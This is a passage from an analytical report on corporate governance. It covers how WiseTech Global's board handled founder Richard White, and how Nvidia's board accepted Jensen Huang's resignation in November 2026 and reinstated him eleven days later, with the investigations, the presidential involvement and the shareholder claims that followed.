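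Another pension fund, HESTA (2025), kept its shares and put WiseTech on a watchlist in May. It cited White's conduct, the board's lack of independence and uncertainty over succession. HESTA said it could escalate by voting against directors or selling its shares.

Many investors wanted White back. Matthew Haupt, a portfolio manager at Wilson Asset Management, which owned WiseTech shares, told Whitley that the danger had been a loss of talent. He took White's return as "an implicit guarantee that personnel won't be sacrificed for non work-related incidents". White told analysts that customers around the world cared little about governance in Australia. Haupt's distinction between work and non-work incidents looked weaker three weeks later, when the board published its findings about a supplier contract and misleading statements to directors.

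The board also commissioned a survey of its 50 largest institutional shareholders. The board White led summarised the results in WiseTech Global's *Update on Shareholder Engagement Survey* (2025), which reports "overwhelming support" for his continued involvement. The respondents also wanted more independent directors and a clear succession plan, so they had not necessarily endorsed him as chair.

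At the annual meeting in November 2025, 49.5% of votes opposed the company's pay report. Australian law excludes senior executives and directors from this vote, so White's shares did not count. Opposition above 25% is a "strike", and a second strike the next year triggers a vote on whether most of the directors must stand for re-election. White could have voted his shares in any such election. Only 18 of 157 large listed companies received a strike in 2025, according to PwC's *2025 AGM Season* (2026). But The Nightly's *Emotional Richard White sheds tears at WiseTech AGM* reports that the protest was mainly about short-term bonuses, so the vote is a poor measure of opposition to White.

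The vote on Isaacs's re-election suggests how much opposition a large shareholder's votes can hide. The Australian Shareholders' Association's *WiseTech AGM 2025* (2025) records 21.84% of votes against her. If White voted for her and turnout was similar to that on the ordinary resolution, about 38% of the other votes were against her.

### Power through the chair

| Period | White's position | Chief executive | Chair |
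|---|---|---|---|
| Until October 2024 | chief executive and director | White | Richard Dammery |
| October 2024 to February 2025 | consultant, without a board seat | Andrew Cartledge (interim) | Dammery |
| February 2025 to July 2026 | executive chair and head of product development | Cartledge, then Zubin Appoo | White |
| Since July 2026 | executive director and chief innovation officer | Appoo | Raelene Murphy |

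In some ways White had more power as executive chair than he had as chief executive. He now led the body that supervised the chief executive, and he kept control of products and strategy. WiseTech Global's *Executive Chair agreement & update on succession planning* (2025) describes a ten-year contract under which he reported to the board he chaired and shared charge of succession planning with a board committee. On paper, the contract made him easier to dismiss, because it required 12 months' notice instead of two years'.

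In July 2025 the board appointed Zubin Appoo as chief executive. Appoo had worked directly with White between 2004 and 2018, according to WiseTech Global's *Appointment of Chief Executive Officer* (2025), and had returned that April as his deputy. The Nightly's *Zubin Appoo* reports that Andrew Harrison, by then the lead independent director, said the board had looked for someone who could "seamlessly partner" with White and also act independently. Familiarity with the products was a sensible qualification, and shareholders in the survey had asked for it. It also meant the chief executive was unlikely to become a rival to the founder.

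White stepped down as chairman only after another scandal. In June 2026 newspapers reported that the Australian Federal Police were investigating allegations that he had exploited a woman's immigration status for sex. He "emphatically" denied the allegations and said he was unaware of any investigation, according to Human Resources Director's *WiseTech chairman 'emphatically' denies AFP human exploitation probe allegations* (2026). WiseTech's shares fell 18% in a day, according to International Business Times' *WiseTech Global Shares Crash 18% as Police Investigate Founder Over Trafficking Allegations* (2026).

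On 7 July Raelene Murphy, who had joined the board in January, replaced White as chair. White said the media attention was a distraction from the business. In WiseTech Global's *New Independent Chair appointed & succession planning update* (2026), Murphy said she had passed on shareholders' "strong feedback" to White and the board, and that her own experience of him was "totally at odds with media reports". She might later have to judge the allegations, so it would have been wiser not to comment on them. The board announced no new inquiry and said it would monitor developments.

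### How the investigations ended

ASIC and police officers searched WiseTech's Sydney office on 27 October 2025, looking for documents about alleged trading in the company's shares by White and three employees. The trading allegedly took place between late 2024 and early 2025, when the company was dealing with the complaints and the board dispute. WiseTech Global (2025) said it knew of no charges and that there were no allegations against the company.

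In October 2026 ASIC sent no-action letters to White and two employees. It also closed a separate investigation into WiseTech's governance, but was still investigating one person from outside the company, according to International Business Times' *WiseTech Global Shares Climb Nearly 5% After ASIC Clears Founder Richard White* (2026). A no-action letter is only a decision not to proceed, so the headline's "clears" overstates it. The federal police then closed their investigation without taking action against White. He had therefore lost the chair over allegations that led to no charge, but had kept all his positions after the findings he accepted in March 2025. The share price fell sharply over the allegations, whereas a board that he chaired decided what to do about the findings.

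WiseTech still faces a competition investigation and a shareholder lawsuit over its financial disclosures for 2019–20. Shareholders approved the pay report at the annual meeting on 27 November 2026, so there was no second strike. The shares rose 16% that day to A$54.33 after executives said profits might exceed their forecast, as The Queenslander's *Tech billionaire upbeat as firm moves past turbulence* (2026) reports. White remains an executive director and still owns more than a third of the company.

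## Nvidia in 2026: resignation, refusal and reinstatement in eleven days

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, in 1993 and had led it ever since. He had about a tenth as much voting power there as Richard White had at WiseTech, where White's shares could decide most contested votes. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned. He had admitted being unfaithful to his wife, and newspapers had reported an affair with a woman whom American intelligence agencies suspected of spying for China. On 17 November the board's chair said the directors did not intend to bring him back, but they reinstated him on 23 November.

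At Uber, WeWork and WiseTech, it is hard to separate the effect of the founder's votes from that of outside pressure. Nvidia's directors faced almost no formal constraint and, unlike OpenAI's, had an interim chief executive who wanted the company to carry on. They had also publicly refused to reconsider. The pressure that changed their minds in six days was therefore almost entirely informal.

### A founder with 3.58% of the votes

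Every Nvidia share carries one vote. Nvidia's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) lists 870.6 million shares for Huang in March, or 3.58% of the total. That made him the largest individual shareholder, but the fund managers BlackRock and Vanguard held 7.43% and 7.31%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant*, contrasts him with Mark Zuckerberg, who has about 60% of Meta's votes with 13.4% of its equity. Nvidia's bylaws let the board remove the chief executive at any time and for any reason. Huang himself said in a podcast that January that if the directors think a chief executive isn't doing the job, "that CEO is let go".

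Huang had no quick way to replace the directors either. Nvidia's shareholders elect the whole board every year, but the last election was in June 2026. Between annual meetings, only shareholders who together have held at least 15% of the shares for a year or more can request a special meeting. Huang could have reached 15% with the help of both BlackRock and Vanguard, but not with only one. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Proxy Rules Set Conditions for Any Jensen Huang Board Nomination* (2026) relays a Reuters report that he might qualify to put his own candidates in the company's voting papers, because he and entities tied to him had held more than 3% of the shares for over three years. He would still have needed other shareholders' votes to elect those candidates at the next annual meeting.

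### Four positions in fifteen days

On Sunday 8 November, Huang apologised to employees in an email that the company published as *A Message to Our Company*. He wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife, named nobody else, and promised to cooperate with a board investigation. The board announced the same day that it was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Nvidia said that independent directors would oversee the investigation with outside lawyers. It said the directors had "no reason to believe" that the affair had compromised national security or company secrets, and had "confidence in Jensen and his leadership team". They expressed this confidence two days before Nvidia named the investigating lawyers, Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

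The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026), which cites a securities filing. The vote was unanimous, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). Huang also gave up his board seat. On 12 November, Nvidia announced that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would be interim chief executive while it searched inside and outside the company for a permanent one. It also named Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, as its first chair.

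Nvidia did not explain why Huang left. The Associated Press ties the resignation to his admission of the affair, which is plausible, but the directors knew about the admission on 8 November and still expressed confidence in him. In the next three days they may have learned something more, or decided that the reports were doing too much damage. They may have asked him to resign or agreed when he offered. Their silence became a problem when they reinstated him, because nobody outside could tell whether the original reason for his departure still applied.

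Some observers credited the board with asserting itself. Whitehead and Nash (2026) suggested on 16 November, in *The resignation of Jensen Huang marks the end of an era*, that the board's intervention might end an era of governance, especially at companies developing the most advanced AI.

The third position followed a day later. *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Bond and Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Huang had said he would be "honored" to return if the board allowed it. Jones answered at the start of Nvidia's quarterly results call, telling investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Jones did not promise that the directors' intention would last, but investors had little reason to expect it to change within the week. The board also announced a new committee on national security and export controls that day.

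The directors voted to reinstate Huang on the evening of Sunday 22 November, unanimously as before, and announced the result the next morning. Nvidia said that after several discussions and meetings with him, the board was satisfied that he was being candid and could lead the company. It said the board had also "received input from senior levels of the United States government", which made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. Jones said the decision was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers. The investigation would continue, so the board had now declared its confidence in Huang twice without waiting for the findings.

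### What the government told the board

Reporters described two kinds of conduct that could concern a board. One was Huang's relationships with Nvidia employees. Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reports two such relationships. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing the New York Times, writes that one was with an executive who reported to him. A relationship with a direct report raises questions about pay, promotion and whether the employee was free to refuse.

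The other was the suspected spy, a Chinese businesswoman. Beijing denies that she is a spy. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026), reported that American security agencies also believed she was involved in possible smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, where US export controls restrict their sale. None of this establishes that Huang knew of any spying or smuggling. In his email, he wrote that he was committed to protecting the company and supporting American national security.

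President Donald Trump wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" that Huang's return posed "any risk" to national security, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*. The New York Times reported that the administration also wanted to assure the directors that Huang was not facing criminal charges. Such an assurance would not establish that he had done nothing unlawful, since federal investigations were still under way and prosecutors could bring charges later.

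The public cannot check the basis for these assurances. Mollman points out in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Nvidia did not identify the officials involved or say what they knew. Parts of the government also saw the matter differently from Trump. The New York Times reported that he pressed for Huang's return despite the concerns of his national security agencies. On 15 November, Fortune quoted his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if Nvidia were a bank, "a lot of the executives would be removed".

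The assurances could address only the security question. Officials may know more than Nvidia's directors about a suspected foreign agent, but they have no special knowledge of whether a chief executive treated his subordinates properly or told his board the truth. The directors had their own conversations with Huang on those matters.

### The share price

Nvidia's shares fell 4.3% on 12 November and closed at $166.19, which still valued the company at about $4 trillion. Selling was heavier the following week, the week of Jones's refusal. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by Friday the Nasdaq stock index had lost all its gains for the year. When the company announced Huang's return on Monday, its shares rose 29% before the market opened and were up about 34% by midday, enough to reverse a fall of about 25%. The S&P 500, an index of large American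 companies, rose 5%.

Investors plainly thought Nvidia was worth much more with Huang than without him, but these figures probably overstate the difference. During the fall, investors were also learning about suspected espionage and federal investigations, which could have hurt Nvidia under any chief executive. Some of the 34% rebound must have been relief about the government, because investors learned from the same announcement that Huang was back and that senior officials saw no security risk. A company whose chief executive has the president's support may also seem less likely to face harsh new export rules.

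Another reason for the wider market's reaction was that some investors, Nolan reports, feared Nvidia would invest in or support other AI companies less without Huang. His departure therefore threatened firms whose shareholders had no say in who ran Nvidia.

When the directors explained their decision, they did not mention the share price, but their holdings, listed in Nvidia's notice to shareholders, gave them a large personal interest in it.

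| Director | On the board since | Shares in March 2026 | Value at $166.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Stevens | 2008, and from 1993 to 2006 | 34.1 million | $5.7 billion |
| Tench Coxe | 1993 | 30.6 million | $5.1 billion |
| Harvey Jones (chair) | 1993 | 7.0 million | $1.2 billion |
| Brooke Seawell | 1997 | 2.5 million | $417 million |
| Dawn Hudson | 2013 | 369,000 | $61 million |
| Stephen Neal | 2019 | 185,000 | $31 million |
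| Aarti Shah | 2020 | 26,000 | $4.3 million |
| John Dabiri | 2020 | 15,000 | $2.5 million |
| Melissa Lora | 2023 | 1,800 | $0.3 million |

A tenth director, Suzanne Nora Johnson, joined in July 2026, after Nvidia compiled these figures. If the other nine still held the same shares in November, their holdings were worth about $12.4 billion in total, and each 1% fall in the share price cost them about $124 million.

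Jones would have lost about $52 million on 12 November alone. That evidently did not change his mind, because five days later he still told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. The larger fall that week might have changed it, but the president began his campaign in the same few days, so the timing fits either explanation.

These holdings can create a conflict of interest, but they also give directors a reason to run the company well, because they lose money when other shareholders do. Shareholders usually want directors to own stock for this reason. OpenAI's independent directors owned none, and critics could accuse them of being careless with other people's money. But a director with billions of dollars in Nvidia shares also has a strong reason to end a fall in the price quickly, even when a slower decision would be better for the country's security or for employees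 who want to see an investigation finished.

### Founders and investors

Other technology founders campaigned openly for Huang. Nolan names Elon Musk, whose companies buy Nvidia's chips, among those who lobbied for his return. On 20 November Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, wrote that he had "never known the tech world to be more unanimous about anything". He thought the only people who disagreed were the directors, whom he described as "not in tech".

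Graham's description of the directors was unfair. Jones used to run Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips, and Nvidia says four of the nine outside directors it nominated in 2026 have industry and technical experience. The founders' unanimity is more impressive, but they had a stake in the outcome. Many depend on Nvidia for chips or investment, and all of them benefit if boards hesitate to remove founders.

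Nobody has documented that the campaign changed a director's vote. It may have made the directors doubt their judgement of how much Nvidia needed Huang, since the people praising him knew the industry well. It may also have helped Huang by influencing the White House. According to the New York Times, Trump decided to help Huang late that week, when the public appeals were loudest. The timing alone does not show that the appeals influenced Trump, who had other reasons to act.

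Founders with large audiences also have less formal power over Nvidia than the big funds do. Musk and Graham could make the board look foolish but could not remove it, whereas a campaign by BlackRock and Vanguard would have carried a credible threat to vote against the directors the following June.

### Employees and customers

The employees' threat to leave OpenAI best explains why its directors gave in when they did. The evidence for a similar effect at Nvidia is weak. Jones said employees and customers would be among those to benefit from Huang's return, and Huang thanked employees and partners for their "extraordinary support", but neither man claimed that anyone had threatened to resign or cancel an order.

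Nvidia's employees also had less leverage than OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff could move together because Microsoft had offered to hire all of them under Altman. Huang had said publicly that he would be honoured to return, and he had not announced a rival company for Nvidia's employees to join. Engineers who expected the company to decline without him might have left over the following year, but gradual departures would not have forced a decision on a Sunday night.

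Customers were in a similar position. A company that builds data centres around Nvidia's chips cannot easily switch suppliers just because it dislikes a change of chief executive. Jones had also told customers on 12 November that he expected the company's commitments and product plans to continue without interruption. Customers' main worry would have been the chips Nvidia designed several years later. The directors may have shared that worry, but it was more a reason to choose the next chief executive carefully than to hurry.

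### The president

Trump's intervention is the only outside pressure the directors acknowledged. Over the weekend of 21 and 22 November he asked the vice president, JD Vance, to talk to Huang and work with the board, according to the New York Times. He also posted that he hoped the directors would rehire Huang, and they met hours later. "I spoke to them, let me put it that way," he told CNBC the next day. "And I convinced them." His communications director confirmed that Trump had been "totally involved".

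It is less certain that Trump took part in the board meeting. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026), the news site Semafor reported that he had dialled in to argue for Huang's return, but Semafor relied on unnamed sources. Trump told CNBC only that he was "represented" there.

The directors and President Trump also described his influence differently. According to Nvidia's announcement, the government supplied information only about national security, and the board judged Huang's candour and ability for itself. Trump said "the board decided to do what we wanted to do". He had a reason to exaggerate, since he was claiming credit for a popular decision that had just lifted the stock market. The directors had to show that they were exercising their own judgement, which gave them a reason to play down his role.

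The president's help could have influenced the directors in at least three ways. It could have persuaded them that Huang was not a security risk, given them an excuse for a decision they already wanted to make, or made them fear what would happen if they refused. The government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and it was investigating the company. Directors so dependent on its goodwill would find it hard to treat a president's wish as mere advice, even if nobody threatened them.

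Tangermann thinks Trump implied that his administration had "strong-armed" the board. The remark he quotes is weak support for this, because Trump says in it that the directors "did ask for assurance on the national security threat". Directors who ask for assurance may already be inclined to say yes. If the falling share price had made them want Huang back and only the espionage reports stood in the way, Trump removed the last obstacle. Neither pressure would then have been enough alone, so it would make little sense to ask which one caused the reversal. The public evidence fits this account at least as well as coercion.

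Governments constrain boards in different ways than investors or employees do. Withholding money would not have worked on Nvidia, because it made $130 billion in operating income in its last full financial year. But a government can change the rules under which a company sells its products, and it may hold secret information that the directors need but cannot verify. A president who can help restore a chief executive he admires could also press a board to dismiss one who has criticised him.

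In 2018 the SEC's chairman considered how much Tesla depended on certain individuals when he settled a case that could have forced Musk out of his job. The SEC had brought that case and had legal authority to settle it, but no law gives the president a role in choosing Nvidia's chief executive. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Trump says he talked Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, compares the episode with the administration's interventions at Intel and U.S. Steel, and quotes an expert who calls the pattern "chaotic state capitalism". Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told The Business Times that the episode was "part of the same playbook", which Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia University calls "Presidentialism". The newspaper reports that this is most visible when powerful chief executives form close bonds with Trump that insulate them from their boards. Trump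 had awarded Huang the National Medal of Science on 8 October, a month before the apology.

Trump also had a financial stake in Nvidia. It was one of his three largest individual shareholdings at the end of 2025, worth between $12.5 million and $58 million, and his latest disclosure showed purchases of up to $380,000 in the weeks before the scandal. The White House said that outside advisers manage his investments without direction from him, and Gioino found no evidence in the disclosures that he had directed the trades. When asked whether the market's fall had influenced him, Trump said, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." His stake gave directors a reason to want the intelligence agencies' own opinion, even though it does not make his assurance false. Nvidia has not said whether they got that opinion.

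### Whether the directors were right

Dan Ives, a technology analyst at Yorkville Ives & Co., said that the board "knew it had no choice but to bring him back". Formally, the board did have a choice. No shareholder could have replaced the directors that month, Kress was running the company, and the board could have continued the search it had announced. Ives's argument makes more sense as a claim that Nvidia and the American technology sector would lose so much without Huang that no responsible board could accept it. Graham went further and called the original decision "a huge mistake".

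The directors' own reasons suggest a better defence. By 11 November, intelligence agencies had linked their chief executive to a suspected spy, and their lawyers had only just started work. The directors could not have known whether he was a danger to the company or about to face charges. By 22 November, they had questioned him several times, seen how shareholders reacted to his departure, and heard from the government, which knew far more about the espionage claims than they could find out. If they let him go because of uncertainty, they were right to reconsider once they learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared, however embarrassing it was. They could still dismiss him if the investigation found something worse.

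This defence depends on a reason for the resignation that Nvidia never gave. If the directors were mainly worried about Huang's relationship with someone who reported to him, or had stopped trusting him, the government's assurances were irrelevant. Their finding about his candour also rests on what he told them. WiseTech's first review partly cleared Richard White by relying on his own account, and the lawyers later found that he had left out important facts. Nvidia's lawyers might yet confirm everything Huang said, but the board had no completed findings to compare with his account when it voted.

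Critics said the board had surrendered its independence. Kathleen Day, who teaches at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, told the Associated Press that it was "crazy" to bow to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation. She wanted shareholders to demand a new board. Peter Cohan of Babson College thought the directors should have listened to Trump and then kept looking for a new chief executive. He said that by giving in, they had taught Huang that "he can do anything he wants, and he will get away with it".

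Cohan's conclusion is too strong, since Huang did lose his job and remained under investigation after he got it back. A more careful version of the argument is that the board's threat to dismiss him is less believable than it was on 10 November, when nobody had tested it. A board can supervise a chief executive only if he believes that it might dismiss him, and Huang now knows that these directors tried to manage without him and gave up after eleven days. If the investigators report serious misconduct, the same directors would have to remove him again, probably with the same president opposing them and the same losses in the market.

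Other critics blame the board's membership. In *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, published before the company announced his resignation, Tian (2026) and the management scholar Jeffrey Sonnenfeld accused the directors of idolising Huang. Nada Kakabadse of Henley Business School told the Associated Press that directors stop being independent after about eight years. Five of the ten who reinstated Huang had served longer than that, and three had first joined the board in 1993, the year he co-founded the company. Nvidia counts all of them as independent under stock exchange rules. It also employs Huang's son and daughter and a son of the director Aarti Shah, though none of the three is an executive officer.

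Long friendships do not explain the reversal well, because the same ten directors voted unanimously both to accept Huang's resignation and to undo it. Those friendships may explain why the board expressed confidence in him on 8 November and why it was ready to believe him two weeks later.

The critics have a stronger case when they object to the board's haste. The board did not have to decide that Sunday and could have waited for its lawyers to report. Placing Huang on leave from 8 November would have removed him from daily control during the investigation without committing the directors to part with him. Even after accepting his resignation, they could have announced that they would reconsider it once they had the findings. Either course would have given them a reason to reinstate him that depended less on the president.

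The cost of waiting depends on why the shares fell, and eleven days was too short a time to find out. If investors were right that Nvidia was worth a quarter less without Huang, an investigation lasting months would have delayed a recovery worth hundreds of billions of dollars and might have driven away customers and staff. If the fall was mostly panic, the price would have recovered as Kress met her targets and the company found a successor.

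## Nvidia after the reinstatement: investigations, committees and lawsuits

Nvidia's directors can still dismiss Jensen Huang, and their lawyers were still investigating him in early December 2026. The SEC could ask a court to bar him from running a public company, and shareholders could vote him off the board, but either would take months or years. Most of the other bodies examining the affair can act against the company or its directors more easily than against him.

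| Channel | Possible consequence for Huang | Possible consequence for Nvidia or its directors |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors' investigation | dismissal, or a cut in pay, if the board acts on the findings | evidence of what directors knew |
| SEC | civil fine; court order barring him from office | fine; corrected disclosures |
| Justice Department | criminal charges | criminal charges |
| California attorney general | penalties under state law | penalties under state law |
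| Commerce Department | penalties, if he took part in a violation | fines; loss of export licences |
| Congress | more questioning; prosecution if he lied | subpoenas; tougher export laws |
| Derivative suits | damages, paid to Nvidia | damages from directors, paid to Nvidia |
| Securities class action | damages, which companies and insurers usually cover | damages, paid to investors |
| Shareholder vote | loss of his board seat | loss of directors' seats |

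### The board's own investigation

A committee of independent directors runs the internal investigation with outside lawyers. Like any board committee, it answers to the full board, which has already decided to keep Huang. When Nvidia reinstated him, it said the investigation would "proceed to conclusion", and it was still under way on 4 December.

Nvidia first described this as an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. That description left out the conduct that had led to his resignation. The company's announcement of 12 November gave no reason for his departure. On the results call five days later, the chair, Harvey Jones, said Huang had resigned after disclosing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct", according to Kahl (2026), in *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*. Kahl points out that the government's assurance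 about national security did not address that conduct. Jones's explanation also weakens the best defence of the reinstatement, that the directors had let Huang go mainly because they feared espionage.

The investigation now seems to cover the relationships too. On 4 December Nvidia told the SEC that it could not file its quarterly report on time. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reports that the company cited the board's investigation of Huang and a former executive, as well as a material weakness in its financial controls, meaning a flaw that could let a significant error in the accounts go unnoticed. Nvidia said senior management had failed to set an appropriate "tone at the top" and had not reported their relationships as company policy requires. The company had not missed a quarterly deadline since 2006.

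Eleven days earlier, the board had said it was satisfied with Huang's candour and ability to lead. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the directors learned something in between or thought his failure to report the relationships was forgivable. *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline due to issues with 'internal control'* (Combs, 2026) reports that Huang's testimony to Congress that week contributed to the delay.

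The auditor PwC's earlier approval of Nvidia's controls no longer holds, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). *Nvidia shares fall as filing delay exposes financial control weaknesses* (News Made Clear, 2026) reports that Nvidia maintains the weaknesses caused no errors in its earlier accounts. If that is right, Huang will probably keep his past bonuses, because the rules requiring listed companies to reclaim executives' pay apply only when a company has to correct its accounts. He will still have to certify the late report, including what it discloses about the controls.

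By reinstating Huang before their lawyers reported, the directors chose to "roll the dice" on the findings, in the words of the Columbia law professor Eric Talley, whom Kahl quotes. The surge in the share price when Huang returned was one reason to doubt that they would dismiss him again. But by 7 December the shares were trading at around $130, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia investor sues board for damage caused by rehiring Huang*, which is more than a fifth below their closing price on the day Nvidia announced his resignation. The news about smuggling and financial controls might have hurt the shares under any chief executive, so the fall does not show that investors want him gone. However, directors who received a damaging report could no longer assume that keeping him would protect the share price.

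A pay cut would mean little to Huang. He received $36 million in the last financial year, while the fall in Nvidia's share price from $166.19 to $130 reduced the value of the shares he held in March by about $31 billion.

### Who watches exports inside the company

The board's new National Security and Export Control Committee, made up only of independent directors, oversees trade compliance and national security risks. It is hiring its own lawyers, who will bring in security specialists. This gives the directors advice independent of Huang's staff, which they lacked in November when they relied on the government's assurances.

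Nvidia is also recruiting a chief compliance officer, who will report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. That reporting line indicates that Huang has not returned with more control over compliance, but he has gained more control over security. He told the Senate in written testimony that he was "elevating our Chief Security Officer to report directly to me" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He also mentioned a new vice president of global intelligence but did not say who that person would report to.

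The division is sensible in principle, but the two jobs overlap. A security chief who suspected that someone was using a personal relationship to get information from an executive would tell Huang. Unless the company gives the security chief a way to reach the compliance officer and the export committee directly, they would hear of it only if Huang or the security chief passed it on. The legal and finance departments also still do the routine checks on customers, so the directors will mostly see what managers and the new officer choose to bring them.

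### Regulators and prosecutors

The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-November that the SEC was investigating whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors, according to IANS's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026). The SEC does not comment on whether an investigation exists. The New York Times later reported that the inquiry covered accounting practices and was at an early stage. It could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*.

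The SEC has the most direct legal route to removing Huang without the board, because it can ask a court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of a public company. It sought the same ban on Elon Musk in 2018 but settled, partly because its chairman thought Tesla's shareholders might need him. Huang's defenders could make the same argument, and they include the president, who appoints the SEC's members.

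The state investigations matter more because Donald Trump appoints the heads of the Justice and Commerce departments. On 19 November, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, subpoenaed Nvidia to find out whether advanced chips or confidential information reached China and whether the company misled investors and the public (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on Nvidia*, 2026). He has said he will continue even if Trump pardons Huang (CBS News, *California attorney general says he'll pursue Nvidia probe*). A presidential pardon covers only federal offences. Mollman (2026), in *Nvidia hit with California subpoena over Jensen Huang scandal*, writes that a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing and that no public evidence had established that Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

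American authorities are separately investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre operator, diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, used to run Megaspeed. American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the accusation, and Reuters could not reach her for comment.

Officials had reason to question Nvidia's account of smuggling before the affair became public. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro Computer, an Nvidia customer, with smuggling. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks then asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to investigate whether Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled officials who granted Nvidia export licences, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026).

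Export licences are the Commerce Department's main source of power over Nvidia, which shipped $2.4 billion of data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Refusing them would punish the company whatever Huang knew, but to convict him, prosecutors would have to show that he knowingly took part in a violation.

### The Senate hearing

Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on export controls on 3 December. He had declined to appear before the committee in June. Two days before the hearing, House investigators had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours.

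The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked Huang about smuggling. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang said he did "regretfully" believe smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In October, a company spokesperson had said the claims of diversion had been debunked.

His written statement was more guarded about Megaspeed. He wrote that he had not believed it was diverting chips, and that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. This leaves open whether Nvidia should have known, which is what regulators and shareholders are asking. He also wrote that he never gave Alice Huang confidential information, did not think she was a spy and never received a government briefing about her. Investigators can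 check the claim about the briefing against official records more easily than they can test what he believed.

Senators from both parties were hostile to Huang. Katie Britt, a Republican, suggested that his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety. Warren, the senior Democrat, said the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She accused him of lying to the public and investors to justify selling chips to China.

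Huang also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Trump had said the directors asked for assurance. Both accounts could be true, but Huang's suggests that the administration was campaigning for his return as well as answering the board's questions.

Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors. Their testimony could be more useful than Huang's, because they know why they accepted his resignation and what changed their minds. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December, and Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve its records. Huang was also due before the House Intelligence Committee for a classified hearing on 10 December.

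Congress can publish what it learns and change export law, but it cannot dismiss or fine Huang. A witness who lies to Congress commits a crime, although the Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute. Warren becomes chair of the Banking Committee in January, so the questioning will probably continue.

### What shareholders would have to prove

A Caremark claim would require plaintiffs to show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by having no system for monitoring export risks or by consciously ignoring warnings, of which there were several.

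| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | The New York Times reported suspicions that Megaspeed was helping China evade export controls |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors brought the Super Micro smuggling charges |
| May 2026 | Culper Research, which was betting against Nvidia's shares, alleged "uncomfortably close ties" between Huang and Alice Huang |
| June 2026 | Warren wrote to Nvidia's general counsel and to Brooke Seawell, the director who chairs its audit committee |
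| October 2026 | The New York Times reported that American intelligence believed Alice Huang was a Chinese asset |

The claim that Nvidia had no monitoring system looks weak. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a claim proceed against Boeing's directors, who had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before two fatal crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, as Tian and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld recount. Nvidia likewise had no dedicated export committee until November 2026, but it had a global team checking sales, and its audit committee may already have supervised that work.

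Plaintiffs have more support for a claim that directors ignored warnings. Warren's letter, described in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026), went to a named director, so they would not have to prove that the board had seen press reports. The directors could answer that Nvidia had reviewed Megaspeed and found no evidence of diversion. Tian and Sonnenfeld ask who carried out that review, whether it reported to independent directors or to management, and whether any director knew of Huang's relationship with an executive of the customer under review. Board minutes could contain many of the answers. If they show that directors discussed the review and reasonably relied on it, the claim would probably fail even if the review was wrong.

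Huang's secrecy also complicates the case against the directors. Rob Jennis, trustee of a trust that owns Nvidia shares, filed a derivative suit in Delaware on 4 December. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026), he alleges that the directors had discovered a year of lies by Huang before they took him back. If Huang did deceive the board, the claim against him is stronger, but it is harder to argue that the directors knowingly ignored the relationship.

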